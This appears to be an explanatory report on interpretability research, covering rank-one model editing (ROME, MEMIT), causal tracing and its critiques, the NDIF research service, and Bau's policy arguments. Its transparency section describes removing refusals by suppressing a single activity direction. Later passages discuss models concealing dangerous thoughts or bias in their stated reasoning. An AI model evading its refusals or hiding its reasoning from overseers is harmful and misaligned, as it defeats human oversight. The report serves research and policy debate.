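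They also used ablation to repair images. In about ten minutes, a person could find 20 units responsible for visible flaws by looking at the ten images that most activated each unit. Ablating those units lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance from 43.16 to 27.14, where a lower score means the generated images are closer to real ones. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. The test images were ones that strongly activated the faulty units, so the gain over all images would be smaller.

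Other interventions had limits. In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 units per object removed most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suspected the network had learned that a conference room always has chairs. Windows were about as hard to remove from bedrooms. In a generator of churches, turning on 20 door units produced doors that suited each building in size and style, but turning them on in the sky or on a tree produced no door. Later layers evidently suppressed it, and the researchers could not say how. So the units cause objects to appear, but they work in groups, and the rest of the network limits their effects.

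### From switching units to rewriting weights

A generator trained on photographs of churches also produced watermarks, because some of its training images had them. Of 1,000 generated images, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 had it at the bottom. Ablating the 30 units most closely linked to the text removed all of it from the middle but left text at the bottom of six images. Ablating 60 units reduced that to four images but began to distort the rest of the picture.

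In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau, Liu and colleagues, including Zhu and Torralba, removed all of the text by changing one layer's weights in a single direction. They treated the layer as a memory, an idea from the 1970s. The weight matrix W stores pairs of keys and values, and multiplying it by a key k returns the value v = Wk. In a generator, the key is the incoming activity at one position, and the value is the patch of pattern the layer produces there.

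The task is to store a new pair (k*, v*) while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. The old keys form the columns of a matrix K, and their values form the columns of V.

1. Assume that training has found the weights W₀ with the smallest total squared error ‖V − WK‖². Then W₀C = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ measures how heavily the old keys use each direction.
2. The new weights W₁ must satisfy W₁k* = v* exactly and otherwise keep the same error as small as possible. The standard method for such constraints, Lagrange multipliers, gives W₁C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is a column of unknown numbers.
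3. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W₁ − W₀)C = Λk*ᵀ, so W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.
4. Putting this into W₁k* = v* gives Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The change is called rank-one because every row is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k*. Suppose keys have two numbers, the old keys use the first number 100 times as heavily as the second, and k* = (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.01, 1), so nearly all of the change falls on the second number. An old key (1, 0) receives only about 1% of the correction, compared with half if C were left out.

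A generator's layers also contain non-linear steps, so Bau and colleagues kept the direction from step 3 and found Λ by numerical search. A user could paste a hat onto one horse, mark a few other horses' heads, and about eight seconds later have a model that put hats on horses in general. In another test, the method turned 92% of the pixels in church domes into spires, against 41% for retraining all the weights. The edits made images less realistic, and raters preferred the unmodified model's images in 64% of comparisons. Bau and colleagues end the paper by naming GPT-3 as a kind of model that people might want to rewrite next.

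### Causal tracing and ROME

Two years later, Bau, by then at Northeastern University, applied the same update to language models with Kevin Meng of MIT and two others. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022), they cite the 2020 paper for the method of inserting a key and value, and thank Torralba for discussions and financial support. This is the clearest case of documented influence in this line of work, since the later paper reuses the equation and shares an author.

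They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. Each layer of a GPT model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. Run it normally and save every internal state. The model answers "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that the model probably gets the answer wrong.
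3. Keep the noise, but restore one saved state, and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

The rise from the second run to the third is the state's indirect effect. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the effect of the feed-forward parts peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

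ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, then changes the weights of one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model. One published edit makes the model describe Pierre Curie, a physicist, as working in medicine. The key k* is the layer's internal activity at the end of "Pierre Curie", averaged over 50 short random contexts. A search finds a value v* that makes the model complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine", while keeping its predictions after "Pierre Curie is a" close to the originals. Steps 3 and 4 above then give the new weights directly, with C estimated from Wikipedia text.

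After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie worked with "a fellow physician" and, given a differently worded prompt, that he invented the first vaccine. It still said that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in astronomy, the same mistake it had made before the edit. When two rival methods were used to make the edit, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist.

Meng and colleagues built a test set, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements of this kind. After editing, GPT-2 XL rated the new answer more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, whose facts the edit should not change, the model still preferred the true answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. The score combining these three results was 89.2, and no other method scored above 66.9.

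One of those methods, Knowledge Neurons, picks out individual neurons linked to a fact and changes the weights attached to them. It scored 35.6, barely above the unedited model's 30.5. ROME instead works with a direction across the whole layer, which Meng and colleagues explicitly contrasted with a neuron-by-neuron view. ROME therefore continued the practice of intervening on a network's internals, but without the focus on single units. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the same update to a language model with a different design from GPT's.

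### Thousands of facts at once

ROME stores one fact at a time, and on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it began to degrade at 32 successive edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts a whole batch together. It drops the demand that every new pair fit exactly and minimises the squared error over old and new pairs combined:

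Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change in weights, K₁ holds the new keys, R is the gap between the new values and what the old weights return, and C₀ replaces C and is scaled to set how much the old facts count. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), so no single layer has to change much. The table gives results on CounterFact for GPT-J, as percentages.

| Model | New answer preferred | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects still correct |
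|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, one edit | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| ROME, 10,000 edits | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

After 10,000 edits, ROME scores the same as random guessing between the two answers. MEMIT scores much better, but its edits still work in only one direction, so changing "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" does not change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Both methods also handle only simple facts with a subject, a relation and an object.

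### Tracing and the best place to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results barely predicted how well editing a given layer would work, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored. The paper compared the two for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, reasoning that editing should work especially well at a layer where the fact is stored. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

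ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. That can't be the only reason tracing explained so little, because they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Meng and colleagues gave a partial answer in the original paper, where they conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. That fits the finding that edits work at many layers, but a successful edit still does not show where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues, who thanked Meng and Bau for discussions, concluded that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where information is carried as the model runs, and they still credited it with showing that the subject's last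 token is important.

They suggested that the same problem may affect other studies that check a location by intervening there, including both of Bau's 2020 papers on vision networks. The ski-resort test seems less exposed to this problem than the edits, because it compared the chosen units with all the others in the layer, and removing those others did little harm to the network's accuracy on that class.

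### Side effects and repeated edits

CounterFact mostly compares the probabilities of two answers, which is an easy test. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let edited models write their answers freely and had another model judge the meaning. A version of Llama trained for step-by-step reasoning gave the new answer only 36% of the time after a single ROME edit, and 1% of the time after a long series of edits. The reasoning contributed to these failures, because the model often returned to the old fact while working towards its answer. ROME also damaged unrelated skills, and accuracy on mathematics was close to zero after 100 edits.

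Ren and colleagues offer an explanation based on the direction of a change in a layer's activity. Activity varies widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a change that is small overall can still be much larger than the normal variation in a direction where activity barely varies. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT tended to be less reliable when this distortion was greater (correlations of −0.86 and −0.96). The correlation was not significant for AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts each update to directions the stored facts do not use. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, and these correlations do not support a much stronger claim.

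AlphaEdit performs best among the methods that change weights. With it, the same reasoning model gave the new answer 46% of the time after the full series of edits, and its mathematical ability barely declined. But the model's score on unrelated facts fell from 15.5 to 8.0, and it rarely drew the right consequences from a new fact. A simple system that keeps new facts in an outside store and looks them up gave the new answer 90% of the time and left the score on unrelated facts unchanged. Unlike editing weights, however, lookup slows every answer.

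Meng and colleagues, however, had presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. MEMIT also inserted its 10,000 facts in one batch, which is easier than making thousands of separate edits. Ren and colleagues themselves say their results don't justify rejecting weight editing altogether, since it may still work under careful constraints. But lookup currently looks like the better way to keep a deployed model up to date.

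Much of the current research on editing addresses these weaknesses. *KLOD* (2026) proposes a method meant to preserve a model's behaviour outside the edited fact, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies the role of normalisation in long series of edits. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) applies editing to models' tendency to recommend software packages that do not exist. Researchers also disagree about how to measure side effects, and *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) examines the kind of test used to score ROME on similar subjects and AlphaEdit on unrelated facts.

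## The later work and public views of Bau, Zhou and Zhu

Bau is the only one of the three who has made language models his main subject. He and Zhou were Torralba's doctoral students at MIT. Jun-Yan Zhu took his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Alexei Efros, then came to MIT as a postdoctoral researcher and worked with Torralba, William Freeman and Joshua Tenenbaum. Bau's *Publications* lists joint papers with Torralba up to 2026 and with Zhu up to 2024, but none with Zhou after 2020.

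### Bau's laboratory at Northeastern

Before working on interpretability, Bau worked on web browsers at Microsoft and search algorithms at Google. After his doctorate he moved to Northeastern University in Boston, where he is an assistant professor.

Bau thinks computer science has made a mistake by accepting systems that nobody understands. In a 2025 interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How Artificial Intelligence Works*, he called it "a fundamental error" to teach students that looking inside a neural network is not their responsibility. He studies finished networks, however complicated, as a biologist would study an organism. Network Dissection took the same approach, but his laboratory now looks at different parts of the network.

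In a second interview in June 2026, Bau told Mounk that most researchers now think in terms of directions rather than individual neurons. He does not consider this a big change, because one extra layer can turn any direction into a neuron. This is mathematically correct, but a layer has infinitely many directions and only a limited number of neurons, so finding the right direction is much harder than labelling every neuron.

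Bau reduces the field to two questions: what information a network's activity contains, and which of that information the network uses. His example is a model that refuses someone a loan. A probe, a small second network trained to read the model's activity, may show that the model has information about the applicant's gender. That doesn't show that gender affected the decision, and asking the model is little help because its training discourages it from admitting bias. Researchers can instead find the direction that represents gender, flip it while leaving everything else about the applicant unchanged, and see whether the decision changes. The MIT group's work addressed the same two questions, using labels for the first and ablation for the second.

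*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), by Sheridan Feucht, Bau and two others, is about attention heads, one of the things the laboratory studies instead of single units. Several heads make up the attention part of each layer. Olah's group at Anthropic had already found heads that copy text word for word. Bau's laboratory found a second set that copies meaning. If the model is repeating an Italian passage, these heads help it produce Italian, but if the surrounding text calls for Japanese, they produce a translation. Given computer code, they can produce a different program that does the same thing.

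Bau gave Mounk a simpler example of such a representation of meaning. "Cat" is "gato" in both Spanish and Portuguese, so a model could translate the word by copying its letters. The logit lens, which applies a model's final word-predicting step to its earlier layers, suggests that the model does not do this. About halfway through the layers, the lens shows English words such as "feline" and "cat", and sometimes the Chinese word for "cat", before the model returns to "gato".

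Bau's student David Atkinson studies whether models can report what they have learned. He trained models on about a hundred choices that an invented person made between ice creams, then asked the models to rate how much this person valued chocolate or a large cone. Large models could give the ratings, although this training had contained no numbers. The location of the new knowledge seemed to matter, since models could report it when training had placed it in early layers but not when it was close to the output. Bau called these results very preliminary. A conference has since accepted a paper on the subject by Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and Bau, *Identifying Introspection from the Inside* (2026). Several laboratories have tried to get models to report the activity of a particular neuron, mostly without success.

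The change of subject also shows in Bau's teaching. The reading list for his spring 2026 course at Northeastern University (2026) includes ROME and work on superposition, probes and circuits, but not Network Dissection.

### How NDIF gives access to large models

The networks in Bau's early dissection experiments were small enough to run in a university laboratory, but large language models can need far more memory. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each fill 810 gigabytes, nearly six times the memory of one Nvidia H200 processor. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters.

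Researchers have therefore tended to study weaker models. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract on the project's tools, surveyed 184 recent interpretability studies and found a 40% gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, between the models researchers commonly analyse and the best ones. Findings about the weaker models may not apply to the best ones.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau directs, keeps large open models running on shared computers and lets researchers send experiments to them. Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the system together with NNsight, the free software that researchers use to write the experiments. A typical experiment goes as follows:

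1. A researcher writes ordinary Python code that names a model, a prompt and the changes to make. The code might save the output of layer 15, replace it with the output from another prompt, and record the new prediction.
2. NNsight does not carry out these instructions immediately. It builds a graph of the calculation, with the researcher's steps inserted between the model's own.
3. The researcher tests the code on a small model on a laptop, then sends the same code to NDIF.
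4. NDIF runs the graph on a large model that is already loaded and divided among several processors. It returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

Causal tracing, which Bau and his colleagues used to develop ROME, needs this kind of saving and replacing. Many users can share one loaded copy of a model because a single experiment may take less than a second. Commercial services are built to return answers and don't offer this kind of access.

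The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for the project in 2024 and has released the money in stages. HigherGov's award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows that the commitment had grown from $1.6 million to $6.2 million by August 2025 and that the award runs until April 2028.

In spring 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed the largest Llama 3.1, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell among its examples. The project also hosted versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. NDIF counted more than 100 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations, though neither number measures how many people run experiments on the service. Access is free, but users of the publicly funded computers need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to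 NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware.

Bau also used NDIF's tools to start ARBOR, an open project on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. He told Northeastern Global News that laboratories otherwise repeat the same basic studies on each new model (*Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models*). More than 30 people had taken part by then.

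NDIF solves the cost problem, but only for models whose developers have released the parameters. It gives no access to the internals of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### The case for computational transparency

In March 2025, Bau, Tom McGrath of Goodfire, Schwettmann of Transluce and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT responded to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) ask for "computational transparency", meaning that outside researchers can inspect and alter a model's calculations as it runs. They recommend sustained funding for projects such as NDIF, computers reserved for interpretability research, and a working group on technical standards at NIST, the US standards agency.

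Their most concrete argument is that the US industry was handing China the lead in interpretability by closing its models. OpenAI had released reasoning models first, and Bau and colleagues considered them superior, but researchers were studying DeepSeek-R1 because they could examine its internals. Bau and colleagues also compare closed AI companies to AOL, which controlled internet access for millions of people and then lost its position to companies that made the open web easier to use. The comparison proves little, since AOL's decline had other causes, such as the arrival of broadband. The authors also had an interest in the outcome, since Bau runs NDIF, and McGrath and Schwettmann helped found organisations that build interpretability tools.

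Developers have serious reasons to keep model internals closed, and Bau gave some of them in his 2024 memo. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it cannot recall them. After Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, people used it to make sexual abuse images of children, and the company had no practical way to stop them. Companies with closed models also fear that competitors will copy them.

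Bau answers that researchers can work on a model without having a copy. Under his proposal, they send their code to run on the provider's copy, and the provider limits how much data comes back. At a hypothetical limit of one gigabyte a day, one user would need 810 days to download as much data as the largest Llama 3.1 model contains. Bau argues that a provider could set the limits so that stealing a very large model would take all users' combined bandwidth for many months, which an attentive provider would notice.

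This addresses the fear of copying well, but it is less effective against misuse, because a person who can alter a model's internals may not need a copy to do harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which Bau co-wrote, builds on evidence that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activity. Someone with full access could suppress that direction without copying the parameters. Bau and colleagues note that providers could monitor what users do. However, safety researchers suppress refusals too, so a monitor would have to judge the purpose of an experiment as well as its code. Admitting only vetted researchers would reduce the risk, but would be hard to reconcile with the "permissionless innovation" that the White House paper recommends for companies.

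### How far Bau thinks the black box has opened

Bau's public statements vary a good deal in confidence. At NDIF's launch he told Northeastern Global News, "We fundamentally don't understand how these systems work", and compared the project to an MRI scanner that can read every neuron at every moment (*NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence*). He later said of recent research that "the black box is not totally opaque" and that "we've turned a corner" (collected in Northeastern Global News' *David Bau in the Press*). These later remarks are only a little stronger than the 2017 description of interpretable units as "just a hint".

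The White House paper goes much further. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton's warning that people facing superhuman AI will be like three-year-olds, but argues that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". Its best evidence is that researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. This shows that people can learn something from a system that outperforms them, but not that they could understand everything important in it. Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to give a complete account of even current language models.

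In the June 2026 interview Bau was more careful, and described work on reading models' internal representations as preliminary. He thinks the work is necessary because the reasoning that models write out before answering is worth auditing but is not a full account. Training a model to avoid offensive or biased text also affects how it writes its reasoning, so dangerous thoughts may not appear there. He imagined a military logistics system telling its operators that it would never send weapons to an unsafe place. Researchers would need to find out whether anything in the model's internal representations supports that assurance.

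Bau takes the danger of deceptive AI seriously and is unusually optimistic that people can detect deception by examining a model's internals. He has also co-written several papers on AI policy, including *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Zhou, Zhu and Torralba did not co-write any of the policy papers on his publication list.

### Zhou's move towards driving and robots

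Zhou had begun to move beyond single units before he left MIT. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018), which he wrote with Yiyou Sun, Bau and Torralba, explains a classification with directions. A network's final layer scores each class by multiplying the image's activity a by a list of weights w. The method first learns a direction q for each of many concepts, then approximates the weights as a sum of a few of them:

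w ≈ s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ

The score w·a then splits into one part per concept, such as s₁(q₁·a) for "bed" and s₂(q₂·a) for "lamp". Each concept no longer has to have its own unit, but the directions q₁ and q₂ still come from a list of concepts that people have labelled.

Zhou finished his doctorate in 2018 and became an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where he continued this work on image generators. He, Yujun Shen and others looked for directions in the random numbers that a face generator starts from. Moving those numbers along one direction made a face older, and along another added glasses.

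Zhou moved to the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2021. Much of his research since then has been on machines that act in the world. His group built MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new road layouts for training and testing self-driving systems, and it studies how such systems can learn when a person takes over the controls. His work on interpretability is now mainly about making these systems understandable to the people who work with them, rather than labelling their internal parts.

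### Zhu's and Torralba's work on image generators

Zhu was already known for image generation when he joined Torralba's group. He had led the work on CycleGAN, which can learn to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras without matched pairs of pictures. After MIT he worked at Adobe Research, and in 2020 he joined Carnegie Mellon University. His later research focuses more on giving people control over image generators than on explaining them.

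*Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (2022), by Sheng-Yu Wang, Bau and Zhu, builds directly on the weight editing that Bau, Zhu and Torralba published in 2020. A user drags parts of a few generated images into new shapes, for example to give cats larger eyes. The method then changes one layer of the generator so that it reproduces those edits, and the new shape also appears in other images. As in the 2020 method, the weights change in only a few directions.

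Zhu's group has also worked on removing concepts from text-to-image models. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), Nupur Kumari, Zhu and colleagues retrained a model to treat a specific concept as a more general one, so that a request for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat produces an ordinary cat. The method trains the model towards a new output without identifying where the concept was stored, so despite the name it is not ablation in the sense of the MIT experiments.

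Attempts to remove a concept from an image model may leave the concept in place. Bau's laboratory develops removal methods, and he co-wrote *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), which distinguishes between a model that has lost the ability to draw the concept and one in which the prompt no longer leads to it. In the second case, another method might still produce the concept, which matters if the purpose was to stop the model from producing abusive images or copying a living artist.

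Torralba has continued to work on such questions with Bau. Their *Concept Sliders* (2024), led by Rohit Gandikota, finds small changes to a generator's weights that adjust one attribute, such as a person's age, while changing the rest of the picture as little as possible. In *Opt-In Art* (2025), they and their colleagues trained a generator on photographs without paintings. It could still learn an artist's style from a few examples, so leaving paintings out of the training data does not by itself prevent imitation.

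A 2026 manuscript by Kelly Cui, Bau, Torralba and others returns to the internals of image-processing networks, examining how models that handle both images and text track where each object is.
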